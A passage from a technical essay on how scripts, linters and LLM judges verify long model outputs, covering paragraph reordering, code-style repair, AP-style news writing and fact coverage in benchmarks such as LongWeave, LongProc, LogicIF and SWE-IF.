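
### Putting paragraphs in order

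In the third scripted task, the model receives the numbered paragraphs of a shuffled text and must rearrange them without changing their content. The script compares the model's order with the original using Kendall's tau:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A pair of paragraphs is concordant if the two are in the right relative order, whether or not they are adjacent, and discordant otherwise. A perfect order scores 1, a fully reversed order scores −1, and random orders average 0.

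A text with four paragraphs, correctly ordered 0, 1, 2, 3, has six pairs of paragraphs. If a model answers 0, 2, 1, 3, only paragraphs 1 and 2 are in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If it answers 1, 2, 3, 0, the three pairs that include paragraph 0 are in the wrong order and the other three are in the right order, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0.

The second answer gets no more than a random order would, although the model misplaced only one paragraph and kept the rest in sequence. Tau penalizes a paragraph for every other paragraph that it ends up on the wrong side of, so moving one a long way is expensive. Other reasonable measures give quite different results:

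| Model's order | Kendall's tau | Paragraphs in the right place | Original neighbors still together, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0.67 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The last measure rates the order 1, 2, 3, 0 as the better of the first two answers. A reader might agree, since most of the text still flows from one paragraph to the next, or might find it worse to have the introduction at the end. Tau can't show which answer is better because it gives every pair equal weight.

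Short texts also make the measure coarse. The example prompt in LongWeave has only three paragraphs, so swapping two neighbors reduces tau from 1 to 0.33. The paper reports percentages but doesn't specify how negative values are handled. Random orders would average 0% if the script multiplied tau by 100, but 50% if it rescaled the range from −1 to 1 to 0–100%.

Tau measures only the order. If the script reads just the paragraph numbers, a model could score 1 by listing them in the right order and leaving out the text, although the prompt says to keep it. A model can also find the order without following the argument. In the example text, a web page about implied powers in American law, one paragraph begins with "Language links are at the top of the page" and another ends with a trademark notice. Both are strong clues to where those paragraphs belong.

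### Results at different lengths

Xiao and colleagues tested 23 models, and much stronger models have since overtaken all of them. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two columns are averages over all seven tasks, including those an LLM judge grades.

| Model | Dictionary | State machine | Reordering | All tasks, 1k tokens | All tasks, 8k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.14 | 19.60 | 90.73 | 63.86 | 42.28 |
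| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.11 | 9.84 | 91.51 | 55.81 | 42.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.94 | 13.46 | 86.68 | 60.44 | 35.75 |
| o3-mini | 43.51 | 33.06 | 78.88 | 62.06 | 30.66 |
| GPT-4o | 42.82 | 9.16 | 64.58 | 56.18 | 25.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.97 | 3.82 | 52.46 | 40.11 | 20.25 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 54.56%. Every model did worse at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000. The state machine was by far the hardest of the three scripted tasks, with a best result of 33.06%, from o3-mini.

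The models failed partly because they lost track as they wrote, and partly because many of them didn't write enough. When the target length rose from 1,000 tokens to 8,000, DeepSeek-R1's average response became 2.8 times as long and GPT-4o's only 1.5 times. A model that stops early can't get the later steps right, even if it got the earlier ones right.

The test conditions may also have hurt the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 responses from Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and sorted the failures into types. In 210 of 1,233 failures, the model never finished reasoning, which left too little room for the answer. Another 172 were "stepwise deviations", in which the model followed the instructions less closely as the output grew. The scripts can't distinguish these causes, so the researchers had GPT-5 label the failures and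 checked the labels by hand.

### Placement in ordinary prose

Dictionaries and state machines are easy to check because each entry or step has a clear beginning and end, but prose usually lacks such clear boundaries. One IFBench constraint requires a keyword at a certain position in a certain sentence, so the script has to find the right sentence first. If it mistakes the full stop in "Dr." for the end of a sentence, it will misnumber every sentence after that.

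Dates or headings can help a script check position. LongGenBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, requires long texts made of many similar parts, such as a year of diary entries. (A 2024 benchmark with the same name combines many short questions.) *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes LongGenBench's constraints as range-related or periodic. A range constraint might require the diarist to be on holiday from July 10 to July 16, and a periodic one might require a visit to the library every seventh day.

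For the library visits, a script could split the diary at the dates, select every seventh entry and look for the word "library". The researcher must decide whether the script should also check the other entries. If it doesn't, a diary that mentions the library every day will pass. If the model omits the entry for February 3, a script that selects entries by date finds one missing day, but a script that counts entries is off by one for the rest of the year.

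Even when the script has the right entry, searching for a word can give the wrong answer about whether an event happened. A search for "library" would count "The library was closed, so I went home" as a visit and miss "I returned my books and borrowed two more". Xiao and colleagues report that LongGenBench uses an LLM judge, and this may be why.

Ye and colleagues raise a different objection, that the parts of such tests don't meaningfully depend on each other. If a model gets one week of the diary wrong, it can still write the next week correctly. LongGenBench can therefore show whether a model retains its instructions over a long text, but not whether it can carry a result from one step to the next.

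### Procedures with one right next step

LongProc tests that ability. In each of its six tasks, the prompt describes a procedure in detail and the model has to carry it out in writing. At every step there is exactly one correct entry, which follows from the input and the earlier entries:

yᵢ = π(X, y₁, y₂, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here X is the input, π is the procedure and yᵢ is the correct entry at step i. LongWeave's state machine fits this description too, but LongProc covers a wider range of tasks and checks them in four ways:

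| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| extract a table from a web page | F1 score for the rows |
| translate pseudocode into C++, line by line | run the program on test cases |
| follow a route from city to city; track what a person in a story believes | exact match with the correct steps |
| reach a target number by arithmetic; plan a trip | test whether the final solution obeys the rules |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's rows that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct rows that the model found. If a web page lists ten films and a model writes eight rows, six of them correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. F1 by itself ignores order, so correct rows in the wrong order would usually pass this check.

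Exact matching is much stricter than a step match ratio. If a model follows a long route correctly but gets the last city wrong, it scores 0 instead of nearly full marks. This is easier to defend for a route, which is useless if it ends in the wrong place, than for comparing two models that both make occasional mistakes. Exact matching can also wrongly fail a model that gets every step right but departs slightly from the required format.

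For the arithmetic and travel tasks, the script examines only the solution. In one example, the model must make 29 from 40, 19, 23 and 7, and a correct answer is 40 + 19 = 59, 59 − 23 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29. The script checks the calculations and the final number, so it can accept any valid solution. But the prompt also specifies a search procedure, in which the model tries each pair of numbers and goes back when a branch fails. A model that guessed the solution immediately would pass without following it.

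Like LongWeave, LongProc found that longer outputs were harder. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.7% on tasks that needed about 500 tokens, 20.7% at 2,000 and 5.3% at 8,000. Ye and colleagues also found more mistakes in the later parts of the responses. The models are from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Instructions made from code

Scripts can also produce the right answers for less uniform procedures. For *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took solutions to programming-contest problems and had a language model, o4-mini, describe each program in ordinary language. The model under test receives the description and an input, and must work out the result in writing, without running code or seeing the original program. The researchers get the right answer by running the program on the same input.

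A model can get the correct result without following the instructions, by guessing or taking a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues therefore added state trackers, which are variables that record what happens along the way, such as how many times a loop repeats. The model must report these values too. It passes an instruction only if its output and tracker values are correct for every test input (about seven on average).

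Their benchmark has 426 instructions. These are some of the results, as the percentage of instructions for which a model got every test input right:

| Model | Output | State trackers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 85.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87.3 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 65.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2 | 27.9 | 20.7 |

GPT-4.1 passed 56.6% of the instructions, but it would have passed 77.7% if the script had checked only the final output and ignored the trackers. Some of the difference probably comes from small counting errors in responses that otherwise followed the procedure.

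Using code as the source also gives the researchers a way to estimate how difficult an instruction is. Their formula is

difficulty = 3D + 2F + C + 0.5L,

where D is how deeply the program nests its loops and conditions, F is the number of function calls, C measures the number of decision points and L is the number of lines. The weights are intuitive rather than derived from data, but the scores do fall as difficulty rises. GPT-5 passed 90.9% of the easy instructions and 74.1% of the hard ones.

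The weak point is the translation from code into words. If the description leaves out a step, a model that follows it perfectly will get an answer that differs from the program's and fail. Zhang and colleagues ran another round of checks with a language model to catch such omissions, and then five co-authors who are computer scientists compared the descriptions with the code line by line. They judged 97% of the descriptions to be complete and correct. If the other 3% stayed in the benchmark, they could account for up to 3 of the 15 percentage points that GPT-5 lost.

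The same method can produce training data, because the program supplies the answer to every new instruction. Zhang and colleagues made 27,324 instructions this way and used them for RLVR on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its score rose by 16.7 points on their benchmark, 31.4 points on ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles) and 4.3 points on MATH-500 (a mathematics test), so the training seems to have improved more than the model's handling of this kind of instruction.

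## Can a program check text against a style guide?

A style guide permits countless texts and only forbids certain features in them, whereas a state machine has one correct output for each input. A program can enforce only the rules that someone can turn into tests. Programmers have already done this for hundreds of code style rules by building linters.

### Repairing badly styled code

In LongWeave's code-fixing task, a script writes a random Python program that runs, and plants violations of Flake8's rules in it. Xiao and colleagues set the probability of a violation at 85%, so the code is full of them. The model has to remove them all without breaking the program. The rules come from six families:

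| Family | Subject | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| E and W | layout | a line that is too long |
| F | likely errors | an import that the program never uses |
| B | habits that cause bugs | a default argument that can change between calls |
| N | names | a function called `LoadDataSource` instead of `load_data_source` |
| SIM | needless complexity | an if-else block that would fit on one line |
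| C4 | building lists and dictionaries | an unnecessary `list()` around a list |

The model can fix a long line by changing only that line, but when it renames a function, it must also change every call to that function, and the program will crash if it misses one. The benchmark therefore scores both how many violations remain and whether the repaired program runs.

The prompt mislabels several rules. For example, it describes B008 as a ban on mutable default arguments and SIM108 as advice about looking up dictionary keys. In Flake8, and in the paper's appendix, B008 covers function calls inside default arguments and SIM108 covers if-else blocks that would fit on one line. A model that relied on the prompt could leave violations in place.

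An empty file runs without errors and has no violations, so Xiao and colleagues add a length score and an LLM judge. The judge is given the original and the repaired code, and accepts the repair only if it addresses the original and is a complete program. Even this seemingly mechanical task therefore depends partly on a language model, and its scores vary greatly with the choice of judge.

None of these checks tests whether the program still does the same thing. If a model changed a plus to a minus while fixing the spaces around it, the program could still run and pass both the linter and the judge. A script could catch many such changes by comparing what the two versions print, but the paper doesn't describe such a check.

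DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on this task, at 70.10%, while GPT-4o scored 40.60% and Phi-4-mini only 0.02%. Since the score is a harmonic mean, one very weak component, such as programs that don't run, could bring it close to zero.

### From 800 linter rules to 30 instructions

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had models write new code in a given style instead of cleaning up bad code. The testbed's original name, Vibe Checker, comes from "vibe coding", in which people build software by chatting with a model and keep whatever feels right.

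They started with the rules of Ruff, a Python linter that has more than 800, and added some instructions about text outside the code, which a linter doesn't examine. They then merged overlapping rules and dropped those that apply only to unusual programs. Next, they tried the remaining instructions on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They removed any that the model followed more than 90% of the time, unless the instruction also made its code fail more often. After a final review by hand, they had 30 instructions, which they named VeriCode:

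| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 9 | no line longer than 79 characters |
| Logic | 9 | at most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | describe each function in Google's format |
| Error handling | 4 | use the name `OSError`, not its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | handle files with `pathlib`, not `os` or `open` |

Every instruction has a pass/fail check, and 27 of the 30 checks use Ruff. The check for line length works like this:

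```
run Ruff on the code with only rule E501 switched on and a limit of 79
pass if Ruff reports no violations
```

The limits are adjustable, so the 30 instructions can produce hundreds of variants. The instructions are not a fair sample of style rules because the researchers removed the easy ones, so a low score on VeriCode doesn't mean that a model's code is badly styled in general.

Zhong and colleagues added the instructions to 1,140 practical programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude 4 Opus chose five relevant, non-conflicting instructions for each task. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of these choices and found no mistakes. The original tasks came with unit tests, so an empty file would fail even though it passes a check for long lines.

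A program can still pass some of the style checks if it contains nothing they apply to. For example, a program that never mentions an operating-system error can't use the wrong name for one. On the practical tasks, seven leading models met 96% to 100% of the error-handling instructions but only 52% to 81% of the documentation ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models reliably follow instructions with a clear, local form in the code. That may be right, but some of the passes could come from programs that gave the rule nothing to check.

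### How style instructions affected working code

The researchers measured working code by pass@1, the percentage of tasks for which a model's first answer passes the unit tests. If S₀ is the score without style instructions and Sₖ the score with k of them, the loss is

FRₖ = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀.

With all five instructions in one prompt, the average loss was just under 6% on the practical tasks and 6.6% on the contest problems. These are four of the 31 models, all from 2025:

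| Model | Practical: pass@1 without instructions | Change with five | Followed all five | Contest: pass@1 without instructions | Change with five | Followed all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.05% | +2.08% | 46.75% | 68.72% | −8.96% | 35.17% |
| GPT-5 | 46.49% | −1.89% | 34.39% | 71.47% | −6.76% | 40.95% |
| o4-mini | 52.28% | −9.56% | 41.32% | 80.95% | −12.29% | 27.20% |
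| Kimi K2 | 47.19% | −2.03% | 30.18% | 63.58% | −16.36% | 11.94% |

The changes are relative, so Kimi K2's 16.36% loss was a fall from 63.6% of the contest problems solved to about 53.2%. In Zhong and colleagues' results, Claude 4 Opus did slightly better on the practical tasks when it had style instructions, although they write that the scores fell for all models.

Some of the lost passes may not reflect worse code. Some unit tests replace Python's `open` function with a fake one. If the model obeys the instruction to use `pathlib`, its code bypasses the fake and the test fails. The researchers warn about this in their notes on the instruction. This problem can explain only a little of the loss, since library instructions made up 2.2% of the instructions in the practical tasks and 0.1% in the contest problems.

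The researchers also tried giving the instructions one at a time, after the models had written a first version. The models then followed more instructions but broke more code, with an average loss of 9.3% on the practical tasks. Repeated editing gives a model more chances to damage a program that already works.

Even the best models struggled to follow all five instructions at once. Claude 4 Opus met 85.6% of the individual instructions on the practical tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have met all five 46% of the time, which is close to its actual result.

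### Do people prefer code that follows instructions?

To compare these scores with human preferences, Zhong and colleagues used ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two models. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. They combined the two scores as

α × IF + (1 − α) × Func,

where IF is the percentage of tasks on which a model followed a single style instruction, and Func is its pass@1 on the original tasks. They then looked for the α that gave the highest correlation with the ratings. On the practical tasks, the best value was 0.4 when they compared the numbers themselves (Pearson correlation) and 0.7 when they compared only the rankings (Spearman correlation).

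On the practical tasks, instruction following alone matched the rankings better than working code alone, by more than 0.1. Working code was the better predictor on the contest problems, which seems plausible because a contest solution has little value apart from being correct.

The best mixture was bound to do at least as well as either score alone, because α could be 0 or 1. The researchers report a clear margin, but they chose α using the same 30 or so models on which they measured the correlation. A more basic problem is that better models tend to be better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that anyone voted for an answer because of its style.

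For *CODEALIGNBENCH*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) showed 30 developers pairs of working programs, asked which they preferred, and had them write instructions for turning the one they liked less into the other. Only 32 of the 228 instructions in the resulting catalog were cosmetic. Most concerned the structure of the code, its speed or the method it used.

A linter can check that a name is in lowercase with underscores, but not whether it is informative. One developer wanted `get_y` changed to `get_height`. Both names pass the linter's test, and only someone who knows what the function does can tell which is more informative. The benchmark therefore checks some instructions with rules and others with an LLM judge, which agreed with people 87% of the time on average.

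### Linters for prose

Manufacturers used programs to check prose long before language models could write it. In the 1980s, the aerospace industry developed Simplified Technical English for maintenance manuals, which mechanics worldwide had to understand. It limits sentences in instructions to 20 words and restricts how writers may use each approved word. "Test", for example, may be a noun but not a verb. Boeing built a program to check its manuals against these rules. Text in a controlled language like this is easier to check because the rules exclude much of ordinary English, whereas a newspaper's style guide allows nearly all of it.

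Modern prose linters such as Vale check ordinary documents. According to Vale, only two of its twelve types of check match patterns. Others count things, measure readability or identify parts of speech. Vale Labs gives a rule for finding the passive voice:

```
"is", "are", "was", "were" or "been"
+ an adverb (optional)
+ a past participle
```

The passive-voice rule catches "the trees were quickly cut" but misses "the trees will be cut", because "be" isn't on its list. It might also flag "the shop was closed all winter", where "closed" describes the shop. Its message, "looks like passive voice", is suitably cautious for a writer, who can ignore it, but a verifier has to pass or fail the text.

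### Sorting the rules of Associated Press style

LongWeave's news-writing task uses a simplified version of the style guide of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. The model receives a topic, the rules and a list of statements, many of which break a rule. It must write an article that includes every statement in the correct style. The rules come in ten categories, which vary greatly in how well a program could check them:

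| What a check needs | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| mostly patterns | dates and times; punctuation; technical terms | "8 p.m.", not "8:00 p.m."; "Aug. 5", not "August 5"; "red, white and blue", with no comma before "and"; "email", not "E-mail" |
| word sense or context | numbers; titles; addresses and places; media references; capital letters | "seven apples" but "7 years old"; "President Joe Biden" but "Joe Biden, the president" |
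| no fixed test | clarity and brevity; overall consistency | "use simple language" |

Even the rules in the top row need care. A script could search for the extra comma with the pattern "word, word, and word". This finds "red, white, and blue" but misses one of LongWeave's statements, a list of three risks that ends with "harm food chains, and create an over-reliance on technology", because the items are longer than one word. A looser pattern might flag any "and" that follows two commas in a sentence. But it would also flag "After the storm, the power failed, and the streets went dark", where the second comma is correct because it separates two complete clauses.

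To check titles, a script would need to recognize people's names and know which job descriptions count as formal titles. To check capitalization, it would have to distinguish "we drove east" from "she grew up in the East". Lists of names and places would help but would always be incomplete.

Scripts can measure only rough substitutes for clarity. LongWeave gives "The aforementioned individual arrived at the location" as an example of unclear writing and corrects it to "The person arrived at the site". A linter could ban "aforementioned" and limit sentence length, but a short sentence of common words can still be confusing.

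A script can detect that an article uses both "email" and "e-mail", but consistency in numbers is harder to check. LongWeave gives "seven" and "8" in the same text as an example of inconsistency, yet its number rules require that mixture in "seven people arrived at 8 p.m."

### Writing out one rule

LongWeave's rules require words for the numbers one to nine, but numerals for ages, amounts, percentages, dates and times. A simple check flags every digit from 1 to 9 that stands by itself:

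```
flag   \b[1-9]\b
```

| Text | Flagged? | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| I have 7 apples | yes | yes |
| she is 7 years old | yes | no, it is an age |
| July 3 | yes | no, it is a date |
| a rise of 5% | yes | no, it is a percentage |
| 8 p.m. | yes | no, it is a time |
| $2.5 million | yes, twice | no, it is an amount |

Five of the six results are wrong. The programmer can add exceptions:

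```
skip a digit after    a month, "$" or a decimal point
skip a digit before   "%", "a.m.", "p.m.", "years old", "-year-old" or a decimal point
```

The check now gets all six right, but it still flags "Anna Lee, 7, won the race", because no word next to the number marks it as an age. It also accepts "In May 7 trees died", because the digit follows a month. Skipping every digit after a comma would fix the sentence about Anna Lee, but the check would then accept "The judges, 7 in all, agreed", which should have "seven". Identifying parts of speech wouldn't help, since 7 is a number in all of these sentences.

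A benchmark's designers know which facts the article should contain, which gives them an advantage over a general linter. If one statement mentions "7 apples", a script can search for "seven apples". But it would miss other phrasings the model might use, such as "seven ripe apples" or "apples, seven of them".

### A language model as the style checker

This freedom to reword is probably why LongWeave uses an LLM judge for the news task. For each statement, the judge finds a passage with the same meaning, if there is one, copies it out and decides whether the passage follows the rules. LongWeave also gives the judge the corrected statement and an explanation of the original error.

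In the timing test by Xiao and colleagues, the judge took 87 seconds to grade one article at the shortest target length and 24 minutes at the longest. Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge, had the best score on the task, 31.76%. It may have favored its own writing, although DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly as high, at 30.56%.

A judge can't be more reliable than its instructions, and some of LongWeave's are faulty. One punctuation rule allows a capital letter after a colon only if it starts a complete sentence or a proper noun. But the example of correct usage is "The following: Rules.", which seems to break that rule, since "Rules" is neither. The benchmark lists the version with a lowercase "r" as an error. A model that applied the rule properly could therefore lose marks if the judge gave more weight to the example.

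In the sample prompt, five of the ten punctuation statements join two complete sentences with only a comma, as in "Tourists flock to see the glowing landscapes, they describe them as otherworldly". Most editors would correct this, but the prompt's punctuation rules don't cover it. The score therefore partly measures whether a model applies conventions that the prompt leaves out.

### Linters at work

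Companies use prose linters mainly to save editors' time. At the software company Datadog, a technical writer on call reviews more than 40 proposed changes a day, according to *How We Use Vale to Improve Our Documentation Editing Process*. Datadog adopted the linter Vale to automate some of its style rules.

Such organizations don't treat every alert as a failure. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, classes misused brand names and pages that would display incorrectly as errors, breaches of general style rules as warnings, and matters of preference as suggestions. The Rubin Observatory, an astronomy project, treats all of its linter's feedback as advisory, according to LSST's *Editorial linting with Vale*. It has also downgraded or switched off some of Google's style rules because they produced too many useless alerts. Anyone who turns such a linter into a verifier must therefore decide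 which alerts count as failures.

Developers have begun to use prose linters on text from language models. Kato's *Introducing Voices* presents a package that turns common writing instructions for AI systems into rules for the linter Vale. The linter applies these rules to every draft, even if the model fails to follow an instruction in its prompt.

Measured results on model-written text are hard to find. In one comparison, the linter Vale and a language model found the same 14 long sentences in a draft. Vale took 70 milliseconds and the model took 46 seconds. But Vale's makers published the comparison, and it covers only one draft and sentence length, which is one of the easiest things to count.

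*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) provides a broader test, though not on model-written text. Ozaki planted 40 violations of a biophysics journal's instructions for authors in an invented manuscript. Twenty-five of them, such as an abstract that exceeded the word limit, required a checker to look at only one place. The other 15 required it to compare two places, judge an order, or notice an omission, such as a table that the text never mentioned.

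A script that used only regular expressions and arithmetic found 31 of 40 style violations in a fraction of a second. The best language model found 36, and the script caught the four it missed. All the language models could run on a small workstation, so stronger models might have found more. The script may also have had an advantage, because the violations and the checks came from the same study. Still, the result suggests that a program can check a large part of a detailed style guide if the guide's rules are as concrete as a journal's.

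### Mixing fixed rules and model calls

A single linter can also combine both methods. Mynampaty, Josephine and colleagues (2026), in *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs*, built LintMe to check READMEs, the files that introduce software projects. The user makes each rule from a series of small operations, of which LintMe has 21. One rule limits emojis:

```
extract     all emojis, by document, paragraph and line
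count       the emojis in each
threshold   fewer than 20 per document, 4 per paragraph and 2 per line
```

Other operations run the commands in a README to see if they work, or send the text and a question to a language model. A user can therefore use code to check for broken links and a model to check for a neutral tone, and get both results in the same list.

The researchers ran LintMe on five well-known READMEs, including those of TensorFlow and Pandas, and compared it with four language models given only a short prompt. LintMe reported an average of 25.4 problems per file, while the models reported 9.6 without a list of rules and 7.25 with one. But nobody had established how many real problems the files contained, so some of LintMe's extra reports could be false alarms, which would also raise its count.

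In a study with 11 users, LintMe missed some violations and flagged some acceptable text. One participant noticed that a rule against offensive language flagged "master" and "slave" separately but missed "master-slave". LintMe rejected the Python code in another participant's README because a rule allowed only Bash, a command-line language, by default. After the participant added Python to the allowed languages, LintMe flagged indentation that looked correct.

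Mynampaty and colleagues wrote 12 rules for recipes to test whether the method would work on other kinds of text. They based the rules on published style guides and common advice, and tried them on recipes from sources such as AllRecipes and The New York Times. Code can check whether a temperature includes its unit. Checking that ingredients have generic names, such as "semisweet chocolate chips", instead of brand names is much harder because the script would need a list of every brand. LintMe can use a language model for that check instead. But the researchers acknowledge that their rules would not flag a recipe that puts a breakfast casserole in the oven before adding the eggs.

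## How can a program tell whether required facts are present?

A recipe can follow every rule in a style guide and still leave out the oven temperature. To catch the omission, a checker needs a list of the facts that the text must contain. Fact coverage is the share of them that it finds:

fact coverage = required facts found / facts required

If a recipe must give ten facts and the checker finds eight, the recipe's coverage is 0.8. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding whether a text contains a fact is often hard because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

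### Five kinds of match

These methods run from the most mechanical to the least:

| Method | What counts as a match | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | the required characters | rejects "B. R. Ambedkar" if the list has "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" |
| String with variants | any of several listed wordings | rejects a wording that nobody listed |
| Number with a tolerance | any number close enough to the right one | accepts a close number that measures something else |
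| Names and relations | a name and a value, joined by the right relation | misses the relation in unusual wording |
| Entailment | a text that implies the fact, according to a trained model | varies, and is hard to trace |

In question-answering research, "exact match" usually means that the whole response must equal the required string, so "in 1961" fails when the required string is "1961". A looser test, often called "contains", searches for the string anywhere in the response. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) treats this test as the upper limit of what a program can accept by matching.

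A carefully programmed checker can avoid many mistakes. *TimeWarp* (2026) is a benchmark for web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. Its checker ignores differences in capital letters, accents, quotation marks and Markdown when comparing an answer with the correct one. It matches only whole words, and it reads "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen" as numbers, which must match exactly unless the task sets a tolerance.

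The tolerance has to suit the kind of number. A tolerance of 1% seems sensible for a population of 57.7 million, since it accepts "58 million" but not "60 million". But for the year 1961, it would accept any year from 1942 to 1980.

String and number checks find the pieces of a fact but don't test whether the response connects them correctly. A script can test this by storing each required fact as a triple, such as (Ashley Bell, birth year, 1961), then extracting triples from the response with patterns or a parser and comparing them with the stored ones.

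An entailment model is trained on labelled examples to determine whether one text implies another, rather than following rules written by a programmer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters. Given a response and a required fact, TRUE produces the same kind of output as a script, 1 if the response implies the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

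### One fact in four sentences

"Ashley Bell birth year 1961" is one of the facts in a prompt from LongWeave's biography task. A simple script could search each sentence of the biography for the name and the year:

```
pass if a sentence contains "Ashley Bell" and \b1961\b
```

| Sentence | Does it give the fact? | Script | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Bell was born in 1961. | yes | pass | correct |
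| Ashley Bell turned 30 in 1991. | yes | fail | false fail |
| Ashley Bell was not born in 1961. | no | pass | false pass |
| Ashley Bell's husband was born in 1961. | no | pass | false pass |

Three of the four verdicts are wrong. A list of variants could include "turned 30 in 1991", but it would also need "turned 40 in 2001" and a similar phrase for every other age. Requiring the exact words "Ashley Bell was born in 1961" would correct both false passes but reject "Born in 1961, Ashley Bell grew up by the sea", which the simple search accepts. An entailment model could judge all four sentences correctly if it can subtract 30 from 1991.

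Denials like the one in the table also occur in real answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how models change their answers when a user disagrees, and marked a response correct if it contained the right answer. Tran warns that this gives credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Edward Hopper. To reduce such errors, Tran had a language model read one model's long answers in full, and screened the other models' answers with a regular expression for negation.

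Searching sentence by sentence also misses a fact that spans two sentences, such as "Ashley Bell was the youngest of three. She was born in 1961." Searching the whole biography would find that fact, but it would create a larger problem by accepting names paired with the wrong years. The same LongWeave prompt says Barry Ballard was born in 1979. A biography that swapped the two birth years would still contain both names and both years, so it would pass on both facts.

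### LongWeave's biographies

The people in LongWeave's biographies are fictional. A script generates a main character with a random background and a type, such as scientist or artist. It then builds a knowledge graph, a network of people, organizations, places, works and events with labelled links between them. Xiao and colleagues convert the part of the graph closest to the main character into triples, with more facts for longer biographies, and put the triples in the prompt. The script also uses a template to turn each triple into a sentence, which becomes a target for grading.

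Scripts produce all the targets, but an LLM judge decides whether the biography covers them. The judge receives the biography with a numbered batch of target sentences and returns true or false for each. It is told not to require exact wording and to ignore writing quality. A good judge would probably avoid all three mistakes that the simple search made about Ashley Bell.

The paper says the task penalizes "missing or fabricated information", but the judge is prompted to check only whether each target fact is present. Coverage is the only score the paper lists for this task, so a model could invent a career for Ashley Bell without losing marks.

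The prompt may even lead the model to invent facts. The published example, which may be shortened, has seven facts and a target length of about 1,024 words. Its main character is an ambassador who took part in an event in 1821, and none of the seven facts connects her to Ashley Bell, born 140 years later. The model has to mention both people in one coherent life story, so it might well make up a connection.

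### Questions about a sales table

For the sales report, a script generates a table of 200 transactions with some deliberate patterns, such as a missed target or an unusually successful salesperson. It then calculates the answers to 20 questions, including who sold the most, how large the average deal was and how many staff met their targets. The model receives the table and the questions, and has to answer them in a report of about 1,024 words.

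Here too, scripts calculate the answers and an LLM judge compares them with the report. For each question, the judge decides whether the report tries to answer it and whether the answer is correct. A script could easily compare two numbers, but it would first have to find the average deal size among the other amounts in the report. The judge can find it, but its instructions set no numeric tolerance beyond "reasonably close".

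The paper's illustration shows why the targets must match the material. The sample report gives an average deal size of $7,633.91, which fits its total revenue and number of transactions. The target gives $14,993 and a different top salesperson, so it evidently comes from another table. This is probably a slip in preparing the illustration, but the same mistake in the benchmark itself would make a correct report fail.

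The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions answered and the share answered correctly. If a report answers 16 of the 20 questions, 4 of them correctly, the shares are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2, and the score is 0.32.

### Copying facts and calculating them

Models did far better on the biographies than on the sales reports. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Biography | Sales report |
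|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.30 | 28.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.58 | 28.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.16 | 24.62 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 83.64 | 35.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 69.86 | 10.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.66 | 13.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.19 | 4.77 |

Every model except the one in the last row scored between 60% and 90% on the biographies and between about 10% and 36% on the sales reports.

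Models probably score higher on biographies than on sales reports mainly because they can copy the biographical facts from the prompt, but have to calculate the sales answers from hundreds of rows. Even Phi-4-mini, which scored almost zero at repairing code, covered about 70% of the biographical facts. The scoring also widens the gap, because the sales score combines two measures and the biography score uses only one.

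Qwen3-32B's failures fit this explanation. In the sample Xiao and colleagues examined, 12.7% of its failures were missing facts, often in biographies, and 10.0% were calculation errors, mostly in sales reports. Only 2.2% were invented facts, but that may be an underestimate because the biography score gives a grader no reason to look for them.

To test how much the choice of judge mattered, the researchers had six models grade Llama 3.1 8B's responses. Its biography score ranged from 57.9% to 60.7%. Its sales score ranged from 11.7% to 13.9% with five of the judges, but the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-14B, gave it 21.7%. These results suggest that recognizing a stated fact is easier than deciding whether a report has answered a question correctly, although judges can agree and still be wrong.

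### How many right answers does string matching reject?

Most of the evidence on string matching comes from short factual questions, for which researchers have long used lists of accepted answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues took 301 questions from a popular benchmark and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged every answer, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements.

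The table compares their judgments with exact matching, in percent. InstructGPT was an early relative of ChatGPT, and the other two systems were built to answer questions from Wikipedia.

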